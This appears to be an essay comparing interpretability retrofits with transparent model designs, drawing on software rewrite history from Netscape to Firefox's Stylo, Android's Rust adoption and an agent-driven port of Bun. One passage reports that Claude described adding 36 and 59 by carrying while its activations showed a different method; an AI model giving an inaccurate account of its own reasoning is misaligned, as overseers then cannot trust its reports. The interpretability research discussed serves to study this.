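# Should Opaque Trained Models Be Retrofitted for Interpretability or Replaced by Transparent Designs?

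## The two strategies and the comparison with software

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. The most capable models today are neural networks, and not even the engineers who trained a network can tell how it works by inspecting it. Some researchers keep the trained network and build tools to explain it, while others replace it with a model designed so that a person can read its workings. Software engineers have long faced a similar choice when they inherit a program that runs well enough but that nobody understands any more. They can improve it piece by piece or discard it and write a new one. Their record is older than machine learning's, and it bears on which strategy suits opaque networks.

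### What a trained network is

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and in most designs applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, the neuron's *activation*, goes to the next layer. A weight is therefore the strength of one connection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines it. Weights stay fixed while the network is in use, whereas activations change with every input. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

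A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random ones, runs the network on examples, and scores the outputs with a formula called the *training loss*. For a language model, the loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all of them slightly, and goes on to the next batch of examples. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers usually follow it with *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training for a particular purpose. Most leading models are *transformers*, a type of network with an "attention" mechanism that gives more influence to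 the most relevant parts of the input.

Ordinary neural networks are *dense*, meaning that almost every weight is nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

### Why nobody can read the weights

*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chris Olah, 2023) compares neural networks with ordinary software. People write a program as readable source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. A network goes from a training goal to a set of weights with nothing like source code in between. In Olah's earlier note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the weights correspond to the binary,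 the architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron, or a pattern across several neurons, to a variable.

A reader can't interpret a weight without knowing what the two neurons it connects respond to, just as they can't interpret a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Researchers can sometimes work out what a neuron responds to. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, Olah's team found a neuron that detects cars, and its incoming weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A *feature* is a pattern like this in a network's activations that stands for something a person can ideally name. A *circuit* is the small set of parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Olah admits that he has no fully satisfactory definition of a feature, and the field uses the word somewhat loosely.

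Networks are hard to understand less because of their size than because many of their neurons have no single meaning. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that fire for things as unrelated as poetry and dice. Compiled operating systems are also enormous, and engineers often work them out eventually, although Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel.

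Testing cannot fill the gap because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, and any set of tests covers only a tiny fraction of them. A readable account of the mechanism would also cover inputs that nobody tried, which is Olah's main reason for wanting one.

People have written small networks instead of training them. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), code sets the weights of small transformers without using any data from the task, and a 200-word description was enough to rebuild a model. All 13 models rebuilt for algorithmic tasks scored 100% on hidden test items, and those rebuilt for language tasks lost about 1.4 points of accuracy on average. However, the large models in general use are all trained.

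### Superposition

The leading explanation for neurons with several meanings is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to work through by hand.

Their smallest case has two features and one hidden neuron. The strengths of the features, x₁ and x₂, are each zero when the feature is absent and between 0 and 1 when it is present. The hidden neuron receives x₁ with weight 1 and x₂ with weight −1, so its activation is h = x₁ − x₂. (It has no ReLU, so h can be negative.) Two output neurons, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), are meant to recover the original strengths. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, at 0.5, then h = −0.5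 and the outputs are 0 and 0.5, which is also correct. But if both are present at those strengths, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so the first feature comes out too weak and the second is lost. Someone who looked only at the hidden neuron could not tell this case from the first feature appearing alone at 0.3.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose that each is present with probability p, independently of the other, with its strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there are no bias terms. A neuron that carried only the first feature would miss the second whenever it appeared, giving an average squared error of p/3. The shared neuron makes errors only when both appear, which happens with probability p², and its average squared error is p²/3. If each feature is present one time in twenty, the shared neuron's error is one-twentieth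 as large.

Training produces the same trade-off. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with room for two features on data with five. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it represented all five, with some interference between them.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how closely toy models resemble real networks. Later work makes superposition in language models hard to doubt, at least at the output end. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. A language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of a few thousand dimensions at most, so the directions for different tokens overlap. In these models, the average squared overlap falls roughly as 1/m,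 where m is the number of dimensions, as geometry predicts for vectors crowded in this way. The measurement treats tokens as the features, so it is less direct evidence about abstract concepts in the middle layers.

Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in their toy networks and found that, at equal width, networks with more of it had lower loss. If superposition is part of how a network of a given size performs well, then a tool that explains an existing network has to undo it, and a transparent design that prevents it has to make up the lost capacity elsewhere.

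### Retrofit, transparent design and conversion

A *retrofit*, or *post-hoc interpretability*, uses tools added after training to explain a network without changing how it computes. Some tools change the input slightly and record how the output changes, while others alter an activation inside the network and measure the effect on the output. A probe is a small separate predictor that learns to detect a concept from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations up into features.

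*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, identifies a weakness common to most of these tools. Their explanations are approximations separate from the model's computation, so the two can differ. For instance, a probe may detect a concept that the network never uses. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model actually computes, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Methods that alter activations give stronger evidence about individual parts, but Gao and colleagues consider the results of these methods hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

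A *transparent design* is a model built so that its human-readable parts produce its output. Other names for it include "inherently interpretable", "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design", which Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat as synonyms in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*. They stress that such a network gives its explanation together with its prediction and needs no separate explainer. That criterion alone would be too loose, since a network could give an explanation with its answer but compute the answer some other way. Gao and colleagues have a stricter test, which they call causal necessity. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output.

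One kind of network for identifying birds in photographs, called a concept bottleneck model, first scores named concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, then picks a species from those scores alone. It passes the test because changing the beak-shape score can change the species it picks. In another version, an ordinary network picks the species while a probe separately reads off the beak shape. The probe fails the test because overwriting its reading has no effect on the species.

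Every active neuron in an ordinary network also lies on a path to the output, so the test means little unless the parts are readable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted measure of readability. Some hybrid designs also include a side channel, which carries information to the output without passing through the named concepts. The side channel improves performance but makes some of the computation opaque again. Gao and colleagues still class these hybrids as intrinsic, which seems generous because a model could pass the test even if its readable parts contribute little to its output.

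*Conversion* changes a trained network's weights, with some further training, to produce a more readable model. Its attraction is that it reuses pre-training that has already been done. Gao and colleagues give the example of B-cos language models. Researchers made these by replacing the ordinary weighted sums in pretrained models with a version that responds strongly only when the input and the weights line up, and then fine-tuning the result. By contrast, the method in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on textures, starts with weights that implement a known algorithm and restricts later training so that the network stays related to that algorithm. This makes it a transparent design, even though it also starts from existing weights.

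Reading the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out leaves the network behind the text opaque. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, while its activations showed one path approximating the total and another computing the last digit.

### Ways of changing a program

A *rewrite from scratch* of a twenty-year-old payroll program replaces all its code with a new program that does the same job. *Refactoring* changes the program's internal structure in small steps while keeping its behaviour the same. For example, a programmer might split one very long procedure into a dozen named pieces, and every payslip should come out as before. In *incremental replacement*, engineers replace parts of the running system one at a time, perhaps the tax calculation this year and the bank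 transfers next year, until little or none of the old system is left.

Whichever they choose, the engineers need to check whether the program still does its job. They usually use a *test suite*, a collection of automatic checks, such as whether the program calculates the correct net pay for an employee who changed tax bracket in June. They can run the same suite on the old and new versions and compare the results. But a suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, and an old program may do useful things that nobody wrote down.

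A trained network resembles a working program that nobody understands. People may depend on it, but it never had source code. Studying the network without changing it is a retrofit, much like reverse-engineering a binary and writing the missing documentation. Conversion, which replaces parts of the network, is closer to refactoring or to replacing a program one component at a time. Training a transparent design from the beginning corresponds to a rewrite from scratch. The comparison is open to dispute, not least because no programmer chose the boundaries between a network's parts.

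### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to all nine cases, three of them from software and six from machine learning.

1. How did anyone check the new version against the old? A software team can run one test suite on both. For networks the nearest equivalents are the loss and scores on standard tasks. A retrofit produces no new version, so there the thing to check is whether the explanation is faithful to the network.

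2. Could people replace parts separately? In a program this depends on how cleanly its pieces divide. In a dense network, superposition means that a change to one neuron can disturb several unrelated features.

3. What did it cost in money, time or performance? For readable models one useful figure is the *compute penalty*, which is how many times more computation the model needs to match an ordinary one. A penalty of ten means ten times the computation for the same result.

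4. What stayed unexplained? The *unexplained remainder* is the share of a model's computation that an explanation or a readable component leaves out. It can be large even where the explained part is convincing, as in a hybrid whose side channel does most of the work.

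## Netscape's browser and other rewrites from scratch

The best-known rewrite from scratch is the one of Netscape's web browser, Navigator. Most people on the web used Navigator in the mid-1990s, and by version 4 Netscape was promoting it as part of Communicator, a suite that included mail and editing programs. Between 1998 and 2002, Netscape and the open source project it founded replaced nearly all of the suite's code. Programmers still disagree about whether the rewrite ruined the company.

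### What Netscape did

Netscape released version 4 of its browser in 1997. By early 1998 it was losing users to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and its managers decided to develop the browser in the open. On 31 March 1998 they published the source code and set up a group called Mozilla to run the project. Mitchell Baker, who helped to lead the group, recalls in her history *The Mozilla Project* that the first plan was to upgrade version 4 incrementally to version 5.

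The plan lasted about six months. Brendan Eich (1998), Mozilla's technical lead and the inventor of JavaScript, announced in *development roadmap* on 26 October that Mozilla would stop work on the old layout engine, the part of a browser that works out where everything goes on the page. He wrote that the features web authors most wanted, such as correct style sheets, had been hard to build on the old code. He told Koman (1998), in *Gecko Changes Everything*, that this was because the old engine drew a page once and kept no record of its structure, so changing one element meant redrawing the whole page. A new engine, Gecko, kept the structure and could redraw part of a page.

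Eich proposed replacing the layout engine and the front ends (the windows and menus) and keeping most of the modules behind them. But the old page editor depended closely on the old layout engine, so it had to be replaced too, and Baker recalls that other large parts followed. She compares the work to remodelling a house, where fixing one problem leads to another. In a 2013 talk, Eich called the result a near-total rewrite and named only two parts that were kept, the JavaScript engine and a library called NSPR.

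Festa (1999) reported for CNET that in April 1999, just after AOL had bought it, Netscape still hoped to ship version 5 of its browser by the end of the year. Jamie Zawinski, one of Mozilla's founders, resigned that month, saying that Netscape should have shipped version 5 within six months of releasing the source code. Netscape never shipped version 5. Richard MacManus's history of the period, *1999*, recounts that a preview of Netscape 6 appeared in April 2000 and that Computerworld called it "too little, too late". Netscape released the finished version later that year, although Eich remembers the engineers begging managers to wait. Mozilla 1.0, which Baker describes as the first useful product of the rewrite, came out in June 2002, and Firefox 1.0 came out on 9 November 2004.

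The team could not rely on comparing the new browser with the old one, because the old one got some things wrong. Koman describes a test page of coloured boxes, written in correct style-sheet code, which Gecko drew perfectly and Netscape 4.5 did not. Eich gave broader evidence in October 1998, when he reported that the new engine could display hundreds of popular websites. After that, Mozilla relied heavily on volunteers for testing. Baker came to doubt that anyone could hire a testing team large and varied enough for a browser, and Mozilla put out trial versions of its main releases to get 50,000 to 100,000 downloads from its keenest users.

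### Spolsky's argument against rewriting

In April 2000, as the Netscape 6 preview appeared, the programmer Joel Spolsky published *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* on his website, Joel on Software. He called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. He argued that programmers tend to think a program they inherit is a mess because code is harder to read than to write, and that they are probably wrong.

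Much of the apparent mess in old code is bug fixes. A function that displays a window ought to be short, but after a few years it may run to two pages. One odd line makes it work on computers without Internet Explorer, another deals with low memory, and a third handles a user pulling out a floppy disk halfway through. Each of these problems took weeks of real use to find. The fix might be a couple of characters long, and nobody wrote down what it was for. A team that starts again discards all the fixes and has to rediscover the problems.

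Spolsky estimates that a rewrite delays the next release by two or three years, during which the company can only ship the old version and cannot respond to competitors. He also sees no reason to expect the new program to be better. The people who wrote the first version have probably left, so the new team has no more experience than they had, and it will repeat most of the old mistakes and make new ones.

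Spolsky recommends refactoring instead, and says his team on a project called Juno did this for several months without introducing new bugs. If one part is slow, programmers can optimise or rewrite that part alone.

Spolsky's other examples come from Microsoft and its rival Borland. Borland tried to turn a product it had bought, Arago, into a Windows version of its dBase database, and took so long that Microsoft Access captured the market. It also rewrote its spreadsheet, Quattro Pro, and the new version surprised people with how few features it had. Microsoft tried to rewrite Word for Windows in a project called Pyramid, then abandoned it. Pyramid wasted a lot of money but did no strategic harm, because Microsoft had never stopped working on the old Word and still had something to sell. These examples suggest that much of the danger of a rewrite comes from halting work on the old product.

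Some of the argument is out of date. In *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, Rob Landley points out that version control, which stores every change to a program with a note from whoever made it, can record why an odd line is there. He adds that many old fixes, such as those for floppy disks and Windows 95, no longer matter. He still agrees that code comes to contain a lot of knowledge and that anyone cleaning it up has to be careful to preserve it.

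Netscape's history also supports Spolsky's remedy less clearly than he implies. He advises replacing a slow or limited part by itself, which is roughly how Netscape began, but the work spread because the parts could not be separated cleanly.

### Whether the rewrite caused Netscape's fall

Spolsky blames the three-year gap between releases for the collapse in Netscape's market share. The best figures for the early years come from the court's findings of fact in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). The court preferred Microsoft's and AOL's internal estimates and counts by AdKnowledge, a firm that logged which browsers displayed its clients' advertisements, to a survey offered by Microsoft's economist. For later years, the analytics firm WebSideStory counted website visitors, and Redmond Magazine (2002) reported some of its figures.

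| Date | Netscape | Internet Explorer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | U.S. Department of Justice (AdKnowledge data) |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | U.S. Department of Justice (AdKnowledge data) |
| March 1999 | 31% | 67% | WebSideStory |
| August 2001 | 13% | 87% | Redmond Magazine (WebSideStory data) |
| August 2002 | 3.4% | 96% | Redmond Magazine (WebSideStory data) |

Netscape had therefore lost its lead before Eich announced the change of plan in October 1998, and was already attracting fewer than 40% of new users. The court attributed this mainly to Microsoft's conduct. By late 1996 the average user saw little difference in quality between the two browsers, and Internet Explorer's share was climbing quickly months before it began winning many reviews. Bundling it free with Windows probably helped, but the court gave more weight to Microsoft's measures as a whole,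 including free distribution licences for other firms and limits on how prominently computer makers could feature Navigator.

Bresnahan and Yin (2010) reached a compatible result in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, which studied how new browser versions spread and how brand shares changed. They found that distribution with new computers affected users' choices more than technical improvements did. If that is right, a better Netscape browser in 1999 would have won back fewer users than Spolsky supposed. Landley blames Netscape's earlier decision to start charging for a browser it had given away.

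However, the later losses were heavier than people expected at the time. A report that AOL's directors read before voting to buy Netscape predicted that Navigator would still have 35 to 40% of usage in late 2000. According to BetaNews' *IE 6 Adoption Soars, Netscape Use Plummets* (2002), WebSideStory's figure stayed at 12% for more than a year, then fell to 7% by March 2002, seven months after the release of Internet Explorer 6. Some of that shortfall could well be due to Netscape having no new browser to offer, but it is hard to say how much. WebSideStory's figure was already down to 31% in March 1999, too soon for the delay to have done much damage, so its method may simply have produced lower figures for Netscape than AdKnowledge's did.

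It is also unclear whether Netscape had a good alternative. A List Apart's *Netscape Bites Bullet* says that a version 5 built on the old code would have shipped much sooner but supported web standards little better than version 4. Frank Hecker, writing for Mozilla's first anniversary, thought that releasing such a version while developing Gecko would have put the whole schedule at risk. Eich said in 2013 that a near-total rewrite is usually a big mistake for a company with a product on the market, and that this one hurt Netscape but helped Mozilla. I find his view the most convincing, though he had a stake in the matter.

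### What became of the new code

Mozilla's browsers began to recover in 2004. InternetNews' *Another Slide in IE's Market Share* (2004) cites WebSideStory figures showing that all Netscape and Mozilla browsers together had 3.5% of the market in June and 6% at the end of October, when Firefox made up half of that share. Baker reports surveys showing about 10% by April 2005.

Firefox, first called Phoenix, was a new front end on Gecko, the engine from the 1998 rewrite. Mozilla's *Phoenix 0.1 (Pescadero) Release Notes and FAQ* calls it a redesign of the browser component. Mozilla also warns there that Phoenix "utilizes large hunks of Mozilla code", so a fault in displaying a page is probably Mozilla's. Eich and Hyatt's plan to make it the project's main browser, in *Mozilla development roadmap* (2003), replaced the user interface and the toolkit underneath it but kept Gecko. These documents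 from the time contradict two other accounts. The History of the Web presents Phoenix as the rewritten version of Mozilla, and Landley says its developers threw away most of the code that remained.

The rewrite had made that kind of swap possible, but it had not produced clean code. Less than five years into Gecko's life at Mozilla, Eich and Hyatt complained that parts of the engine were still "baroque" because of early design limits and layers of patches. They also admitted that the new system for building one interface for every operating system had taken at least as many people and as much time as separate browser front ends would have. They proposed fixing Gecko incrementally, and Mozilla later renewed parts of it one at a time.

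### Building the new version beside the old

In 2019 the developer Herb Caudill tested Spolsky's rule against six cases, which Simon Willison (2019), in *Lessons from 6 software rewrite stories*, lists. Besides Netscape 6 they are:

- Basecamp, a project-management service, in three generations
- Visual Studio and VS Code, Microsoft's programming tools
- Gmail and Inbox, two email services from Google
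- FogBugz, Wasabi and Trello, all from Spolsky's own company
- FreshBooks, an accounting service, and BillSpring, the name under which it tried out a replacement

Basecamp is the clearest success. In a 2015 post on the company blog, Signal v. Noise, David Heinemeier Hansson, one of Basecamp's makers, said his team wrote the second version from scratch because they wanted it to do different things. He compared getting there by small changes to the old code to turning a chair into a table. The team kept the old version, Basecamp Classic, running for customers who liked it. The two versions had separate databases, and customers could use both or move their projects across with some loss. He says that business "went way up" and that keeping Classic secure took only modest effort.

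Several readers replied that this did not refute Spolsky, since the company had thrown nothing away and had in effect launched a second product. They have a point, and Pyramid supports it, because its old program also kept earning money while the new one was in doubt. Another reader objected that Netscape's users could have kept their old browser too. But a project-management tool can do the same job for years, while a browser has to keep up with websites that other people are changing. Keeping an old version in service therefore protects its owner only as long as that version still does what users need.

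### How often large software projects go wrong

These stories don't show how often rewrites fail. Spolsky picked disasters, Heinemeier Hansson described his own success, and much of Netscape's history comes from two people who ran Mozilla. Companies that rewrote a program without trouble, or quietly abandoned the attempt, rarely publish an account of it.

*Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) provides something closer to a base rate. It analysed 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but the overrun came from a minority of projects. One in six went over budget by 200% on average, and over schedule by almost 70%. Those projects alone add about 33 points to the overall average (a sixth of 200), so the other five-sixths must have come in roughly 8% under budget on average.

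Flyvbjerg's group later found that IT cost overruns follow a power law, according to St Anne's College, Oxford. Very large values are much more common in such a distribution than in a bell curve, and if the tail is heavy enough, the average never stabilizes, however many projects are included. A manager who budgets for the average overrun is therefore poorly protected against the worst ones.

These figures cover IT projects in general, without separating out rewrites. They do not compare rewriting a system with improving it piece by piece, so they cannot show which is safer, but they do provide a benchmark for Netscape's delay. In April 1999 the company expected to ship by the end of that year, about 14 months after the decision to drop the old code. Netscape 6 took about two years, some 70% over schedule, and Mozilla 1.0 took about 44 months, more than 200% over.

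## Replacing a running system part by part

Netscape's users waited about two years for the new browser because the rewrite had to be nearly complete before anyone could use it. Incremental replacement shortens the wait by putting each new part into service as soon as it works. Programmers often call it the strangler fig pattern, after the software author Martin Fowler's comparison to vines he saw in the rainforests of Queensland in 2001 (Fowler, 2024, *Strangler Fig*). A strangler fig sprouts in a nook of a tree and feeds on it while growing down to the ground. Eventually the tree may die, leaving a fig in its shape.

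### The procedure

The payroll program described earlier could get a new tax calculation in six steps.

1. The engineers find a boundary, a place where the rest of the program hands over an employee's details and gets back the tax due. Fowler calls such places seams. Old systems rarely have clean ones, so engineers often have to create them.
2. They send every request for a tax figure through a small piece of new code at that boundary. At first it simply passes each request to the old calculation.
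3. They write the new calculation behind the boundary, while the old one keeps working.
4. They run both on the same payslips, pay people according to the old result, and investigate any differences.
5. They switch over, perhaps for one department first, and keep the old calculation ready in case something goes wrong.
6. They delete the old calculation, along with any code that existed only to connect the two versions.

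Microsoft describes a similar comparison for databases. The new system writes each change to both the old and new databases, but keeps reading from the old one until the engineers are satisfied that the two match.

Fowler thinks the lower risk and earlier benefits justify writing the connecting code, even though engineers will eventually throw it away. In his experience, plans to build a new system with exactly the same behavior as the old one usually fail, partly because nobody can work out everything the old one does. He gives no figures for how often either approach succeeds.

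### Firefox's style engine

According to the Mozilla engineer Josh Matthews in *The Story of Stylo*, Gecko, the engine from the Netscape rewrite, had about nine million lines of C and C++ by 2017. Those languages let a program write past the end of a list in memory, or let two parts of a program change the same data at the same time. Mozilla developed a language, Rust, that prevents most such errors, and used it to write an experimental browser engine, Servo.

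The original plan was for Servo to replace Gecko entirely. But a browser has to display existing web pages, and Holley (2017) estimated in *Boiling the Ocean, Incrementally* that reproducing every feature and quirk would take thousands of engineer-years. Mozilla could spare only a handful of people. In late 2015, Bobby Holley and some colleagues began looking for parts of Servo to move into Firefox.

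They chose the style engine, which works out the font, colour and other properties of each element on a page. An element's style depends on its parent's but not on its siblings', so several processor cores can share the work. Mozilla had twice tried and failed to divide this work up in C++. Goregaokar (2017) says in *Fearless Concurrency in Firefox Quantum* that bugs from threads interfering with one another had defeated such attempts in Firefox and other browsers.

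Gecko's style engine depended closely on the code for page structure and layout, so the team had to create a clean boundary around the engine. They made one list of functions that the C++ code could call in Rust and another of functions that the Rust code could call in C++. A tool generated the Rust declarations for the second list, which helped keep the two languages consistent. In some places the Rust code read and changed C++ data directly, which was faster than calling a function but bypassed checks on the data.

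The new engine, Stylo, also called old C++ code from several threads at once, which had rarely happened before. Matthews reports that an automated analysis of everything Stylo could call found more than 30 existing hazards. Replacing the style engine therefore meant repairing some of the code around it.

Holley and one colleague did most of the early work. By June 2016 their code could display Wikipedia quickly, which persuaded managers to commit more people. Mozilla released Stylo in Firefox 57 on 14 November 2017. Two years' work had replaced about 160,000 lines of C++, less than 2% of Gecko's code, with 85,000 lines of Rust.

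#### How Mozilla checked it

Mozilla already had a large test suite for Gecko and required Stylo to pass it. The other release criteria in Mozilla's *Quantum/Stylo* included support for all 375 style properties that Firefox handled, a visual comparison on popular websites, and a crash rate no higher than the old engine's.

Both engines were in the same browser, and one setting switched between them, so Mozilla could also run a controlled trial. Mozilla's *[Shield] Pref Flip Study* records that the trial started on 24 July 2017 with 1% of users of Nightly, the version for early testers. Four in five of them got Stylo and the rest kept the old engine. Mozilla extended the trial to all eligible Nightly users by 10 August, after pausing to fix the most common crash. Even when Stylo became the default, Mozilla kept 20% of Nightly users and 5% of Beta users on the old engine, so that it would know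 the old code still worked if it had to turn Stylo off at the last minute.

These checks still missed a serious bug. The engineers overlooked a safeguard in the old code that stopped certain images from revealing which sites a person had visited, so the new version lacked it. An automated test should have caught the mistake, but they had temporarily switched off the mechanism it relied on to make testing faster. Spolsky had warned that rewrites lose this kind of fix, and it happened here even though only one part was replaced. Switching to Rust did make other mistakes less likely. Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* (2019) counted 69 security bugs in the style code since 2002 and found that Rust would have made 51 of them impossible.

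#### What it gained and cost

With an early version of Stylo, all 26 pages loaded at least 30% more slowly than with Gecko, according to the first results in Mozilla's *stylo*, a record of speed tests. In a later round, six threads were no faster than one. The team fixed several inefficiencies and eventually matched Gecko's speed on these pages, which dated from around 2011 and had too little styling for a faster style engine to make much difference.

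The gains were larger elsewhere. Goregaokar reported that Amazon's homepage loaded 30% faster in the released version, and Mozilla (2017) said that the time needed to compute styles fell in proportion to the number of cores. CSS-Tricks quotes a claim that the engine could run up to 18 times faster, but that is a best case for one step in displaying a page. In the summer trial, pages took slightly longer to load at first and used slightly more memory. Stylo did more work at the start to save time when a page changed later, and Mozilla admitted that it had no good way to measure those savings. The evidence that the style engine was faster is therefore strong, but it is less clear how much difference an ordinary user would have noticed.

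Mozilla kept the old engine in the code until it was no longer needed. Stylo reached Android phones in May 2018 (MDN, *Firefox 60 for developers*), and Mozilla removed the old code in the next version (*Unifdef the old style system code*). The new source code was about half as long as the old, but in test builds described in Mozilla's *Remove the old style system (and use Stylo everywhere)*, Firefox's main compiled library was about 6% larger with Stylo alone than with the old engine alone.

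### Android's old code

Google took a looser approach with Android. From around 2019, its engineers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, and left most of the old C and C++ alone except to fix bugs. Memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, which attackers can often use to take control of a device.

Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019, according to The Hacker News (2025), to the 36 that Google projected for 2024. Together with the percentages, these numbers imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, which probably explains some of the fall in the share.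 If they had stayed at 70, the share in 2024 would still have fallen to about 34%.

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws become rarer as code ages, because people keep finding and fixing them. If a flaw lasts λ years on average and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the fraction remaining after t years is e^(−t/λ). With the 2.5-year average that Google used in a simulation, the fraction after five years is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022), a study of open source software that Google also cites, reports lifetimes that give a ratio of 3.4, which corresponds to an average of about four years.

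Suppose that new C++ code adds 100 flaws a year and that each lasts 2.5 years on average. The total settles at 250, when people remove flaws as fast as new ones arrive. If the programmers then write all their new code in a safe language, only about 34 flaws remain after five years, even if nobody replaces the old code. A partial switch also helps. In Google's simulation, the program doubled in size every six years and the switch to safe languages took ten years. Memory vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end, although there was more unsafe code than at the start.

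Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after somebody finds it, so the formula could underestimate the number of undiscovered flaws in old code. Google was also working to make its existing C and C++ safer, and it acknowledges that this may have contributed to the fall.

The new code has a good record so far. Google (2022) had found no memory vulnerabilities in about 1.5 million lines of Rust. By late 2025 there were roughly 5 million lines, and Vander Stoep reports one such flaw, which Google fixed before release. He compares this rate of 0.2 per million lines with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A ratio based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Google's engineers also undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes.

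Android's old and new code have to work together as long as the old code remains. Google therefore invested in tools that let Rust and C++ call each other, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million. Much of the Rust adds new features, so there is often no older version to compare it with. This makes the approach easier than replacing a part, but it also leaves Google with a lot of old code to maintain.

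### Windows' unfinished Control Panel

Microsoft introduced a new settings app with Windows 8 in 2012 and has been moving controls there from the older Control Panel. In April 2026, Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms it's migrating all Control Panel settings to Windows 11 Settings* reported that the company still intended to move all of them but was proceeding carefully. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11’s Control Panel isn’t going anywhere yet* lists advanced network options, printer properties and parts of device management among the controls that haven't moved. People looking for one of these may start in the new app and end up in Control Panel.

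Compatibility is the difficulty for Windows, which supports many older printers, network adapters and business machines whose drivers (the programs that let Windows control them) depend on the old system. Mozilla could repair the C++ code around Stylo because it controlled both sides of the boundary, but Microsoft can't repair drivers that other companies wrote. Microsoft would also struggle to compare old and new behaviour on every device its customers own, whereas Mozilla could run one test suite on both style engines.

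Clear boundaries between parts make both problems easier. Landley describes how Linux developers replaced the scheduler, the part of the system that shares out processor time, after testing the old and new versions side by side. He credits Linux's modular design for this, because it lets developers swap one component for another that does the same job.

Old and new parts also need to run together, as they do in Windows. But that makes it easy to leave the replacement unfinished, because everything still works and each remaining control is harder to move than the last. TechRadar's *Will the Control Panel ever die?* reports that Microsoft moved the control for changing an account name in a preview version of Windows 11, but that a complete migration is unlikely soon because the company has more urgent work.

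Large organisations can also change their plans before they finish replacing a system. The US Internal Revenue Service spent about $1.5 billion on modernising important systems in the 2024 fiscal year, then paused the programmes in March 2025 to reconsider its priorities. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the tax agency was starting new modernisation efforts instead.

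## Programs rewritten by AI agents

Spolsky estimated that a rewrite would delay a company's next release by two or three years. In 2026 engineers began giving the work to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and correct their own errors with little supervision. With agents, some very large rewrites took days or months.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and people download it about 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves. His team kept finding code that released memory twice, never released it, or used it after releasing it. Rust programs release memory automatically, and Rust's compiler rejects most code with these errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved the program to Rust in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's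 model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation with the same architecture and as few changes in behaviour as possible, and he left improvements for later. He translated everything at once, because a gradual move would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages.

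Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Agents then went through every data structure and recorded how long each field's memory had to last. After a trial on three files, Sumner had the agents translate all 1,448, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled cleanly but would have freed memory while a library was still using it.

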